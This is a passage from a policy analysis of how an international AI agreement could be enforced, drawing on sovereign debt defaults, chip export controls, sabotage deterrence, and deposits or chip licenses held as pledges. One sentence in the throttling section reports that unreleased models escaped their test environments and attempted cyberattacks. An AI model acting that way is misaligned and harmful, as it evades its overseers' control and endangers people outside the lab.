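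The distinction between a sanction and a natural consequence matters for an AI agreement because no government has to decide to impose a natural consequence. If foreign companies left a country simply because an AI race had made investing there more dangerous, its government could not bargain with anyone to bring them back.

### NML Capital against Argentina

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, the banks negotiate as a group. Argentina's default on about $80 billion of bonds in December 2001 shows what can happen when one creditor refuses to join the others.

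In 2005, Argentina offered its bondholders new bonds worth roughly a third of what it owed them. It reopened the offer in 2010, and by then about 93% of the defaulted debt had been exchanged. NML Capital, part of the American hedge fund Elliott Management, had bought defaulted bonds cheaply and refused the offer. It sued for the full amount in New York. Argentina had agreed in the bond contracts that courts there could hear such cases.

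NML won its cases easily but then spent years looking for Argentine assets to seize. In October 2012, it persuaded a court in Ghana to detain the *Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship. In December, an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship because warships are immune from seizure.

NML had more success with a clause in the old bonds that promised their holders equal treatment. Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Argentina was violating this clause by paying the holders of its new bonds and not NML. In 2012 he barred Argentina from paying the new bondholders unless it also paid NML in full, and he prohibited banks from helping it get around the order. In June 2014, Argentina tried to pay only the new bondholders by sending $539 million to the bank that handled their payments. The bank could not pass the money on, and Argentina was in default again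 by the end of July.

Argentina also had a reason not to settle that year, because it had promised holders of the new bonds that they would share in any better offer it voluntarily made to others before the end of 2014. The deadlock ended after Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad again. In February 2016, NML and three other funds accepted $4.65 billion, about 75% of what they claimed. NML's share was about $2.3 billion, for bonds with a face value of roughly $617 million. In April, Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, used part of the money to pay the funds and regained the right to pay its other bondholders.

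NML recovered almost nothing by seizing Argentina's property. It succeeded through an order to the banks that handled Argentina's money, because those banks needed to stay on good terms with American courts. WITA's *How the US Courts Rewrote the Rules of International Trade*, a review of a book by the geographer Shaina Potts, describes the dispute as a late stage in American courts' turn against foreign governments, which took place over about eight decades. The chip supply chain has similar choke points, because a few companies design, make and rent out the most advanced chips, and most of those companies need access to the American market or American technology.

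NML was also unusually determined to punish Argentina. It had no exports to Argentina to protect, it stood to make a large profit, and most of the cost of its campaign fell on others, including bondholders who had already accepted heavy losses and then stopped receiving interest. A government that caught a partner breaking an AI agreement would have many other interests at stake with that partner, so it would be much more tempted to settle early. It also couldn't wait as long as NML did. Argentina took over 14 years to settle, and even one year might be too long for an AI agreement.

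### How sanctions kept Russia from paying

Russia defaulted on its foreign bonds in June 2022 even though it had the money and was trying to pay. After it invaded Ukraine in February, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted dealings with its government. The US Treasury at first allowed American investors to keep receiving interest on Russian bonds, but it let this exemption expire on May 25. Russia sent about $100 million in interest due on May 27, but the money didn't reach foreign bondholders. The 30-day grace period ran out on June 26, putting Russia in default on its foreign-currency debt for the first time since 1918.

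Sanctions are supposed to make keeping a promise more attractive. The sanctions that punished Russia for the war in Ukraine also prevented it from keeping its promise to bondholders, and they removed most of its reasons to want to. Russia had already lost access to Western lenders, so defaulting did it little further harm.

Sanctions by parties to an AI agreement could cause the same trouble. If the agreement required each party to install monitoring equipment containing advanced chips in its data centers, a party under a chip embargo might be unable to buy the equipment. The embargo would then have put that party in breach and given its government a good excuse for keeping inspectors out. An agreement would need to exempt from sanctions whatever the parties have to import to comply.

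### Chip controls as a penalty

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, the most important new controls of Trump's second term came days before his November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. They closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in data centers outside China. They also required licenses for chip exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which the chips were likely to reach China.

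None of these controls punishes China for breaking an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. If they stay in place whether or not China complies with a future agreement, they can't deter a breach. In the running example, the loss from sanctions would then be 0 instead of 20, the expected loss from a breach would fall from 45 to 35, and a state that could gain 40 would cheat. The controls would deter a breach only if the United States lifted them in return for compliance and could quickly reimpose them.

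Rhodium Group estimated how much computing power is at stake by comparing two policies. In one, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under each policy.

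| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If American capacity is the same under both policies, strict controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese firms by about 42% in 2027. By 2030, the reduction is 71% if China's own chip production grows slowly and 40% if it grows quickly. China might comply with an agreement to avoid losses this large. The immediate effect of controls imposed as a punishment would be smaller, though, because chips that China had already bought would keep running. An American cloud company could, however, cut off rented computing power within hours.

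To use chips this way, the United States would first have to give China access to them, which the table shows would reduce the US advantage in 2030 from between five and seventeen times to between three and five. Chinese firms could also use the extra computing power to prepare a breach, at least until they lost access.

The Americans who most want strict controls want them for a different purpose. Rhodium Group says that Anthropic and many security hawks argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if it slows China's as well. Controls meant to hold China back in all circumstances can't also be used to reward it for good behavior. Jensen Huang, who led the chipmaker Nvidia until November 2026, wanted to keep selling to China because tighter controls would push it to make its own chips. Continued sales would preserve more of the threat of a cutoff for later, but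 only if the United States was really willing to stop them.

That willingness is doubtful, partly because stopping sales is expensive for American companies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, and that their industry association has publicly opposed export controls. A wider embargo would cost more. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) wrote that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade. Separating the semiconductor industry alone would also hurt companies in friendly places, above all Taiwan.

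China can also retaliate, because it controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals. It restricted exports of them in 2025, and later that year both countries rolled back many of their new restrictions. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration then held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting the truce. Fear of trade sanctions can evidently restrain a great power, but here it kept the United States from imposing a penalty, and it might do so again if China broke an AI agreement.

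An AI agreement has to bind the United States too, and withholding rare earths is probably the strongest economic sanction China could use against it. This sanction has the same weaknesses as withholding chips. China would lose sales and customers, and other countries would have more reason to open their own mines.

The American government has already bargained over chip controls. In August 2025, it agreed to license sales of certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H20, in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2025). In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a punisher always prefers a share of the trade to a blockade. That outcome is good for a lender, which wants money, but it may not be good for a party to an AI agreement. The 15% payment did not limit what Chinese companies could train on the chips. An agreement could reduce the danger of a punisher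 accepting money instead of compliance by specifying that only a return to compliance ends the sanction.

Private interests can also weaken enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist in November 2026, but only after the reports came out. A country that violates an AI agreement can hope for help from companies in the country punishing it, as debtors once hoped that Western exporters would press for a settlement.

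Each use of the threat also weakens it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive to make its own chips. An embargo would also do little to a state that had already gained a decisive lead, because that state would have the system it broke the agreement to build.

### Throttling as a way to get a deal

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare that the United States should be ready to threaten this kind of pressure, which they called throttling, to get China to agree to a deal in which both countries slow their AI development. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had recently called for slower development at the frontier, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

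Making throttling conditional removes the main flaw of the existing controls, because China could avoid being throttled by agreeing. It also suits both sides' current bargaining positions. China has good reason to fear being cut off from computing power while its own chip production is still small, and the United States would rather not lose the sales.

But a threat that gets a state to sign an agreement may not keep it complying. Once China had signed, the United States would have to stop throttling, or China would get nothing for its promise. China could then stockpile chips and expand its own production, and after a few years the same threat would be much weaker.

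The agreement could ease the pressure gradually, for example by letting Chinese firms rent a fixed amount of American computing power and renewing their access every few months after a successful inspection. China would always have something to lose, and the United States could respond to a small breach by reducing the amount slightly. A small breach would probably never trigger a total embargo, because an embargo is so expensive for the country imposing it.

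China would also have to believe that compliance would end the throttling. It has some reason to doubt this, because the United States has tightened and loosened its chip controls for reasons unrelated to how China develops AI. If China expects new restrictions whatever it does, a promise to lift the current ones gives it little reason to comply. The American promise to stop punishing has the same time-inconsistency problem as the Chinese promise to comply.

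### Who would do the punishing

In an agreement with many parties, each would prefer that others bear the burden of enforcement. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, included this temptation in a model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a prize, and each can either take safety precautions or skip them and move faster. Skipping them risks a disaster in which the developer loses its winnings.

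In the model, if skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, developers' choices depend on the risk of disaster. Above 78%, they choose safety without any pressure. Below 33%, they skip the precautions, which is also best for society by the model's measure. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all were careful, but each developer does better by rushing.

The researchers then let developers promise each other beforehand to be safe. A developer that breaks its promise is slowed down as punishment. If the other developer imposes the punishment, it slows down too, so some developers keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others. An outside institution could also punish the cheater without slowing anyone else. Voluntary promises backed by either kind of punishment led to good outcomes for society at every level of risk. Punishing every risk-taker, including those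 who had promised nothing, did worse in some cases because it suppressed useful innovation.

The model supports making sanctions conditional on a promise. But Han and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, which is why even a 33% risk can look acceptable. They also assume that each developer can see when the other has cheated. More realistic assumptions would make sanctions more necessary, because a disaster can hurt others too, and harder to apply, because cheating can be hidden.

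Governments with many interests at stake, such as the United States and China, will trade away sanctions against each other. An outside institution whose only job was to enforce the AI agreement might partly solve this problem because, like NML, it would have no exports or trade truce to protect. It would still depend on governments to carry out its decisions. The parties could commit themselves further by passing laws in advance that suspend chip licenses or cloud access when the institution confirms a breach, although a legislature can repeal such a law.

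### Threats to disable a rival's AI projects

Some researchers think that the great powers already face a much stronger deterrent than lost trade. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, called this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go as far as bombing data centers. Because each state would know this, none would try.

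Sabotage would deter mainly by taking away what a state hoped to gain. Suppose a breach would gain a state 40, its rivals have a 50% chance of detecting it, and sabotage after detection has a 60% chance of destroying the whole gain. The expected gain falls to 28. Even if trade sanctions add nothing, the expected losses from the other consequences of a breach are 35, so the state does better by keeping its promise.

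This threat is also more believable than an embargo in one respect. In Bulow and Rogoff's model, creditors have to profit from seizing goods, or the debtor will ignore their threats. A state values stopping a rival from gaining a decisive lead very highly, and may prefer a dangerous attack to permanent inferiority. A trade deal would be unlikely to dissuade it, but it might accept inspections or a shared limit on development instead, which would be a good result.

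The threat is much less believable for a small breach. Few governments would attack the territory of a nuclear power because it had exceeded a limit on training runs by 20%. In 2025, critics including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, given the danger that sabotage would escalate into war. A cyberattack is less risky, but it might delay a project by only a few weeks. The victim can restart a training run from a saved copy, move work to other data centers and defend them better.

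Another critic, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argued that states would struggle to tell how close a competitor was to superintelligence, so they could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. A state that feared a mistaken attack would have reason to hide its projects or strike first.

An AI agreement could make the threat of sabotage safer by defining what counts as a breach and providing for inspections. Without an agreement, each government has to guess which of its projects would provoke an attack. A state that stayed under agreed limits and let inspectors in would have much less to fear. The threat of sabotage would also help deter the largest breaches, against which trade sanctions are least effective.

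Sabotage works only if rivals act before the violator's new system can defend its data centers or make retaliation too dangerous. They may not yet be sure by then that a breach has occurred. Waiting for better evidence makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also gives the violator time to gain these protections.

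## Assets pledged in advance

Under a pledge, a state hands over something valuable when it signs an agreement and gets it back only if it complies. Sanctions and sabotage both depend on someone deciding to act against a violator, usually at some loss to themselves. A pledge avoids most of that problem because the holder only has to keep the asset.

Forfeited assets (K) were only 10 of the 90 at stake in the running example, but a larger pledge could make up for weakness elsewhere. For example, if partners forgive a breach after three years, deterring it requires an 85% chance of detection. Raising K from 10 to 43 would lower the required chance to 50%.

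### What makes a good hostage

Medieval rulers often guaranteed their promises by handing over hostages, sometimes their own children. The economist Oliver Williamson saw the same logic in business. A supplier may have to build a factory that can make parts for only one customer. Once the factory exists, the customer could cancel the order or demand a lower price. The supplier takes less risk if the customer has first pledged something it would lose by canceling. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) distinguishes such commitments, which protect a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage.

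A pledged asset, or hostage, works best when it is valuable to the giver and nearly useless to the holder. A holder who could use or sell it might provoke or invent a breach to keep it. In Williamson's illustration, a king who loves two daughters equally does better to send the plainer one, because her captor is less likely to want to keep her. As another safeguard, each side can pledge something to the other, so that both have a reason to comply.

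A hostage also fails if the giver can bear to lose it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a story from England's twelfth-century civil war. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son William to guarantee that he would surrender a castle, and then prepared the castle for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to do it. He had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, and he had accepted a pledge that he could enforce only by killing a child, which is much harder than keeping a sum of money.

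### Revenue pledged to foreign lenders

Bulow and Rogoff wrote in 1989 that the assets creditors could seize from a defaulting government were "generally negligible". But some governments have pledged large parts of their revenue.

The Ottoman Empire stopped paying its foreign bondholders in the mid-1870s. In 1881 the sultan signed over taxes on spirits, fish, stamps and, in some districts, silk, along with income from the state's tobacco and salt monopolies. A council controlled by the bondholders would receive this money until the empire paid off its debt. According to The Globalist, the Ottoman government preferred this to having officials of the European powers run its finances, the alternative proposed at the Congress of Berlin in 1878.

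The council's agency, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected the pledged taxes itself. In return, the bondholders had cut the debt by nearly half and accepted interest of as little as 1%. In 1903 they gave up more of the principal in exchange for 4% interest, and the government became entitled to three-quarters of any surplus the administration collected. The arrangement also helped the empire borrow again.

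The empire lost much of its independence under this arrangement. In June 1914 the government expected about 28 million liras of revenue, of which about 14 million would go to the administration, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The empire also needed the great powers' consent to raise its customs duties. France and Russia agreed to an increase with conditions, but Britain and Germany blocked it because of a dispute over the Baghdad Railway. Ordinary people resented the system, and clashes between tobacco smugglers and the monopoly's armed guards killed many people. Tuncer (2020), in *Leveraging Foreign Control*, concluded that the success of foreign control depended on world politics as well as on the empire's own institutions. After the empire fell, the new Turkish state took the revenue back.

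In the Dominican Republic, a foreign government held the pledged assets. From 1905 American officials ran the customs houses, which provided most of the state's income. They gave 45% of the receipts to the Dominican government and set the rest aside for creditors in a New York bank. Under a 1907 treaty, creditors settled claims of more than $30 million for about $17 million, which the government paid by issuing new bonds backed by the customs revenue. The customs houses collected more than before, and the bondholders were paid. But the country could no longer increase its debt without American consent. The United States cited a breach of that rule when it occupied the country in 1916, and American control of customs lasted until the early 1940s.

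In both countries the pledged revenue came from inside the debtor's territory, and foreigners could collect it only because stronger states backed them. Lenders today prefer to keep the money where the borrower can't reach it. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) examines 620 secured loans that Chinese state-owned lenders made to governments and public bodies in 57 developing countries between 2000 and 2021. The loans were worth about $420 billion, nearly half of all such Chinese lending.

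Gelpern and colleagues found that Chinese lenders prefer cash as security and rarely take ports or railways, contrary to a common assumption. In a typical arrangement, the borrower's state oil company sells oil to a Chinese state company, which pays into an escrow account that backs the loan. The borrower can withdraw money from this account only on agreed conditions. Where the researchers could identify the bank holding the account, it was Chinese 79% of the time and was usually the lender itself. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender can take what it is owed from the account without going to court.

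In 14 countries, most of them poor commodity exporters, the known balances in these accounts averaged 24% of a year's payments on external public debt. One stream of export revenue can back dozens of loans for 15 or 20 years. The contracts are usually secret, so parliaments and auditors may not know how much of their country's income is already committed. Renegotiation and enforcement are secret too, which makes it hard to tell how much lenders have recovered from the accounts after defaults.

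Kenya's railway loans from China Eximbank, a state-owned lender, show how much the location of an account matters. The two escrow accounts were at a Kenyan bank and were supposed to hold a total of $500 million by 2020. They held about $288 million that year and $193 million in 2022. Gelpern and colleagues found no sign that China Eximbank used its legal remedies. The lender may have preferred to keep bargaining, but it was also relying on a bank that the borrower's government regulated and partly owned.

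A pledged asset can lose its value even if nobody interferes with it. In 2014 the trading company Glencore and several banks lent Chad's state oil company about $1.45 billion, to be repaid in crude oil. Oil prices then crashed, and the parties had to renegotiate the loan in 2015 and again in 2018 (Africanews, *Glencore, banks and Chad reach deal on over $1 bln oil-backed loan*, 2018). Ghana pledged revenue from refining bauxite for a road-building program, but the revenue never came in.

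### Deposits for climate agreements

Pledges to lenders usually bind only the borrower. In a climate agreement, though, every state is tempted to leave emissions cuts to the others, so economists have proposed that every state pay a deposit. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) works out how large the deposit would have to be.

Suppose five states each promise to cut emissions by 10 units. Cutting one unit costs a state 3 and brings each of the five states a benefit of 1. If all five keep their promise, each pays 30 and gets 50, for a net gain of 20. A state that cheats while the others comply pays nothing and still gets 40, so all five are tempted to cheat. If they all cheat, none of them gains anything.

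Now each state first pays a deposit to a neutral institution, which refunds it if the state makes its cuts. A state that cheats saves 30 but loses the 10 it would have gained from its own cuts, so the deposit must be more than 20. In general, the deposit must exceed (a − b) × c, where a is what each unit of cuts costs the state, b is what the state itself gains from that unit, and c is the number of units it promised to cut.

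| What one state does while the other four comply | Its net gain with no deposit | Its net gain with a deposit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes its cuts | 20 | 20 |
| Makes no cuts | 40 | 15 |

If any state refuses to pay its deposit, the institution returns all the others and no state is bound. A state therefore risks almost nothing by paying. The institution doesn't need much power, since it only has to resist demands to return forfeited deposits. Gerber and Wichardt thought this would be far easier than collecting fines.

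The formula assumes that everyone can see who made their cuts. If cheating had only a 50% chance of being detected, the deposit in the example would have to be more than 40. As a partial remedy, Gerber and Wichardt suggested making each state prove that it complied. A state that couldn't do so would lose its deposit, even if nobody could prove a breach. An AI agreement could apply this rule to the chips a state had declared, but no state could prove that it had no secret data center.

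The economists Hans Gersbach and Noemi Hummel proposed a more gradual version. Industrial countries would pay an initial fee into a global fund, and participating countries would also pay in the revenue from their emission taxes. The fund would then pay each country back in proportion to how much it had cut emissions relative to the others. This suits emissions, which a country can cut by a little or a lot. It would suit an AI agreement less well if the main danger were one very large training run.

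States have several reasons to refuse to pay a deposit. Some can't afford to pay for the deposit and the emission cuts at the same time, which in the example takes just over 50. A rich state may not want to leave so much money idle, or may suspect that the institution would keep it unfairly. A state that thinks it might have to break the agreement will see the deposit as a likely loss.

The deposits take effect only if everyone pays, so a single state can block the scheme. Gerber and Wichardt showed that if the institution also keeps a small fee, there are two stable outcomes, in which either every state pays or none does. Any state that expects another to stay out will stay out too. In laboratory experiments, though, refundable deposits increased cooperation even when they were too small to make cheating unprofitable, apparently because they helped people coordinate.

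### Chips as a pledge

Advanced chips look like a natural pledge for an AI agreement, since a state that lost them would lose much of its ability to train large models. Unlike a cash deposit, chips placed out of the state's reach would also reduce what it could gain from a breach (G).

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that would put chips under international monitoring. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to put all such clusters in declared sites, where inspectors could check what they were being used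 for.

The chips would stay in their own country and could keep their existing owners. They would not be hostages in Williamson's sense, because the host state could expel the inspectors and take back the chips. By the draft's figures, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the treaty's limit in under three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about four months. Expelling the inspectors would immediately alert the other parties, so monitored sites do a lot to raise the chance of detection (p), but they do much less to raise the value of what the host forfeits (K).

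Under the draft, the governing council could order a violator to forfeit its chips, and might be able to disable them remotely. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would make such decisions by consensus. Either could presumably block an order against itself, while a smaller country could not.

A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and either destroy its large clusters or move them abroad to a place the council approved. The state would give up these assets only on leaving, when it has the least reason to do so. A government that left the agreement to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, and the threat of force would be the only deterrent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

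Scher and colleagues also describe three stronger arrangements, which they left out of the draft. Each would put the chips at least partly beyond their owner's control before any dispute began.

| Where the chips are | How a violator loses them | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| At home, under inspection (the draft) | The council orders the state to give them up | The state refuses |
| At home, with mutual kill switches | The other side shuts them off for good | A rival uses the switch to get ahead |
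| At home, with licenses that several states must renew | The licenses expire | A rival refuses renewal to win an unrelated dispute |
| In a third country | The host confiscates or destroys them | The host keeps them, or gives in to pressure |

Expiring chip licenses come closest to a real deposit. The chips stop working unless the other side renews their licenses, so the penalty takes effect if that government does nothing. With a kill switch, the government would have to decide to act, and it might hesitate, as Stephen did. Licenses work only if the owner can't remove or bypass the lock, and no chip yet has a lock that secure.

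Chips make poor collateral in one respect, because they are just as useful to the holder. A rival that had custody of them would therefore have a motive to declare a breach. Disabling the chips instead of confiscating them would remove that motive, but the United States and China are competitors, so each would still gain from the other's loss. A kill switch that let one shut down all the other's data centers in an afternoon would be a weapon. Licenses that expired a few at a time, over several months, would be safer, because a state that unfairly lost the use of some chips could respond in kind while the rest still worked.

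The dispute over Ottoman customs duties involved a subtler abuse. Britain and Germany used their control over something the empire needed to get what they wanted on another matter, without claiming that it had broken a promise. If American approval kept Chinese data centers running, some future administration would similarly be tempted to ask for concessions on trade or Taiwan in return. China would expect this, and that alone might keep it from signing. An agreement could require both sides to renew licenses automatically unless inspectors reported a violation, but a government determined to use its leverage could ignore that rule.

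### How quickly the pledge loses value

Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. If pledged chips lost 30% of their value each year, a pledge worth 100 at the start would be worth 34 after three years and 17 after five. A pledge can safely lose value as a borrower repays a loan, but the temptation to break an AI agreement may grow over the same five years.

The state would therefore have to hand over new chips worth 30 every year to keep its pledge at 100. Chinese lenders deal with the same problem by requiring a minimum balance, but Kenya's accounts fell far below theirs without any known penalty. Under a 1981 settlement with the United States, Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million in a Dutch account to pay American claims. It topped the account up for about a decade, then let it fall below the minimum. A rule that new chips come with built-in locks would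 be harder to neglect, since each purchase of new hardware would renew the pledge.

### Money, and who would hold it

Cash keeps its value better than chips and is easier to hand over. Suppose a state would gain $50 billion from modestly exceeding the limit and had a 50% chance of being caught. A $100 billion deposit would be just enough to deter it, even with no other deterrent. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves and could afford that. The United States could too, although Congress would have to approve the money, and a deposit in dollars would be less of a sacrifice for the country that issues them. But no plausible deposit would deter a state that expected a breach to give it lasting military superiority.

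Countries would find it difficult to agree on who should hold the assets. Gerber and Wichardt suggested the World Bank, but it is based in Washington, the United States is its largest shareholder, and an American has always led it. China also watched Western governments freeze Russia's reserves in 2022, and may not want to leave more of its money where they could reach it. The risk of losing assets may also fail to deter a country. Russia's reserves were exposed when it invaded Ukraine, but it invaded anyway, perhaps because nobody had told it in advance that it would lose that money.

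Rival states have agreed on a holder before. In January 1981, when Iran was holding 52 Americans captive, Algeria's central bank took charge of nearly $8 billion of Iranian assets in an account at the Bank of England. Once Algeria confirmed that the captives had left Iran, its central bank released the money, much of it to pay Iran's debts to banks. The United States and Iran had broken off relations, yet they completed the exchange within hours, partly because anyone could see whether a plane had taken off. The holder of an AI deposit would have to judge whether a state had trained a forbidden model, probably from incomplete evidence, and the losing side would accuse it of bias.

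McEvoy pointed out in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* that a penalty must be large enough to deter cheating and that others must be willing to impose it. A larger deposit is a stronger deterrent, but a holder with weak evidence would be more reluctant to keep $100 billion than $1 billion. The agreement could address this by having a state forfeit 5% of its deposit for obstructing an inspection and all of it only for a proven, large breach.

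### Exchange in small steps

States that don't trust anyone to hold their deposits could still put less at stake at one time. Gerber and Wichardt suggested dividing a large contribution into stages and reusing the same deposit for each. In their climate scheme, a state with only 45 could not pay for the full cut and the deposit, which together come to a little more than 50. If it made the cut in two halves, each would cost 15 and need a deposit of just over 10. The state would get the deposit back after the first half and could reuse it for the second, so 45 would be enough.

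Smaller steps also make cheating less attractive. In the running example, a state gained 40 from a breach. If the two sides gave up their freedom to train large models in ten equal steps, a state might gain only 4 by cheating at any one step. With a 50% chance of detection, a pledge of 10 creates an expected loss of 5, which would be enough to deter cheating even without sanctions or lost cooperation.

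The treaty draft has such a plan, which begins with declarations and information exchanges and reaches binding limits only in its third stage. Scher and colleagues also considered bringing data centers under monitoring in order of size, with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Inspectors could then start with the sites that matter most and are easiest to find, but states would have more time to hide the rest.

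This method works best when each side gives up something it can't quickly take back. If each step meant destroying some chips or moving them to a third country, a state that cheated at the seventh step would still have lost what it gave up in the first six. But if each step were only a promise not to use chips that remain at home, after ten steps the state could reverse them all at once and would again gain 40.

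Negotiators also can't make the steps small if the danger comes all at once, as the advantage does with Powell's mountain pass. If AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves at a particular scale of training, the step that crosses that scale will be large however the negotiators divide the others. They would also have to agree on what that scale is, and nobody can yet predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

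## Domestic costs of a breach and the promises of earlier governments

Unlike a pledge, which is useful only if someone outside the country holds it, harm at home (H) does not depend on an outsider, because a government that defaults often hurts its own banks, companies and voters. Earlier governments can pass laws that increase the harm a default or a breach would do to their successors.

### Banks and citizens who hold the debt

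Governments borrow at home as well as abroad, and domestic banks are often large lenders. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014), in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*, model banks that keep spare money in government bonds until good investments come along. When the government defaults, the banks lose that money and lend less, so companies invest less and output falls. The government saves what it owed to foreigners, but it does better to repay if the lost output is worth more than those savings.

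A default does more damage where banks borrow heavily. Suppose two banks each have 10 of their own money, and the first has borrowed 40 and the second 90. If each loses 5 on government bonds and has to keep its ratio of debt to its own money unchanged, the first bank's assets must fall by 25 and the second's by 50.

Gennaioli and his colleagues listed 110 defaults between 1980 and 2005. In the 46 countries with enough data, private credit fell by 2.5% of GDP after a default, controlling for growth, inflation and other warning signs. It fell further where banks held more government bonds, although that result was only marginally significant. Banking crises may have caused some of the defaults, since 74 defaults came with a banking crisis and in 30 of those cases the crisis started first. But credit still fell after a default when the economists controlled for earlier crises.

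A government would do less damage at home if it could stop paying foreigners and go on paying its citizens. Broner, Martin and Ventura, in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, show how trade in bonds can prevent this. Suppose foreigners hold bonds with a face value of 100 and expect the government to pay only citizens. They offer the bonds to citizens, who bid the price up to 100 because they expect to be paid in full. By the time payment is due, the foreigners have their money and citizens hold all the bonds. A default would then only move money from some citizens to others. Citizens as a group would be better off refusing to buy, but each gains by buying at any price below 100.

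The government can interfere with this trade by restricting payments abroad or threatening not to pay the new owners either. Broner and colleagues therefore suggest that countries might want their bonds to trade in deep foreign markets, where their own governments have less control. Parties to an AI agreement lack this protection, because a state that relies on a rival's restraint can't sell its claim to the rival's citizens.

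Growth is typically one or two percentage points lower after a default, according to Sandleris, and lower still if there is also a banking crisis. But it is hard to tell how much of this harm the default causes. Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Ugo Panizza found that output generally falls before a default, and that the recovery tends to start with the default.

### What a default cost Argentine companies

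NML Capital's lawsuit against Argentina gave economists a way around this problem. The American courts' rulings changed the chance that Argentina would default on its new bonds, but gave investors no new information about its economy. So if Argentine shares fell after a ruling in NML's favor, the likely reason was the greater risk of default. Hébert and Schreger (2016), in *The Costs of Sovereign Default: Evidence from Argentina*, studied 15 such rulings. They estimated the chance of default from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure investors against default.

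Each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of default within five years reduced the value of Argentine companies' shares traded in New York by about 6%. Between January 2011 and the default in July 2014, that chance rose from about 40% to 100%. This implies that the rise cost the companies about 30% of their value, even though they were legally separate from the government and its creditors had no claim on their property.

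Exporters, large companies and subsidiaries of foreign companies lost more than the usual movements of their shares would predict. The result for foreign subsidiaries fits Cole and Kehoe's theory of general reputation. Banks also seemed to lose more, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm it.

Only 12 companies had shares trading in New York, and share prices measure investors' expectations, which may be wrong. The method would also give wrong results if the rulings affected companies other than through default, for example by changing the government's chances of staying in power.

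These losses were large, but they did not prevent the default. Hébert and Schreger calculated that if companies listed only in Argentina lost value at the same rate, the total loss was well above the face value of everything the country owed to creditors who had refused its earlier offers. The government called those creditors "vultures" and would not pay them in full. Domestic harm deters a government only to the extent that it cares about the people harmed, or that they can remove it from office. Argentina settled only after voters elected a president who promised to do so.

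### Whether constitutions make promises credible

A constitution can give people who would lose from a default the power to block it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England's constitution began to do this after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

Lenders had good reason to distrust earlier kings. In 1617, James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest, then repeatedly made his lenders renew the loan. They didn't get their principal back until 1628, under his son. In 1672, Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

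After 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with money to lend. It could also audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. James II's overthrow had shown that a king who ignored the new rules could lose his throne. In return, Parliament voted the king enough tax revenue to reduce his need to cheat. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and would have had to suspend its own payments if the government had stopped paying it.

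Parliament might have been tempted to default too, but it shared power with the Crown and the courts. Only the Crown could propose spending, and independent judges could protect contracts. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40% of national income. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

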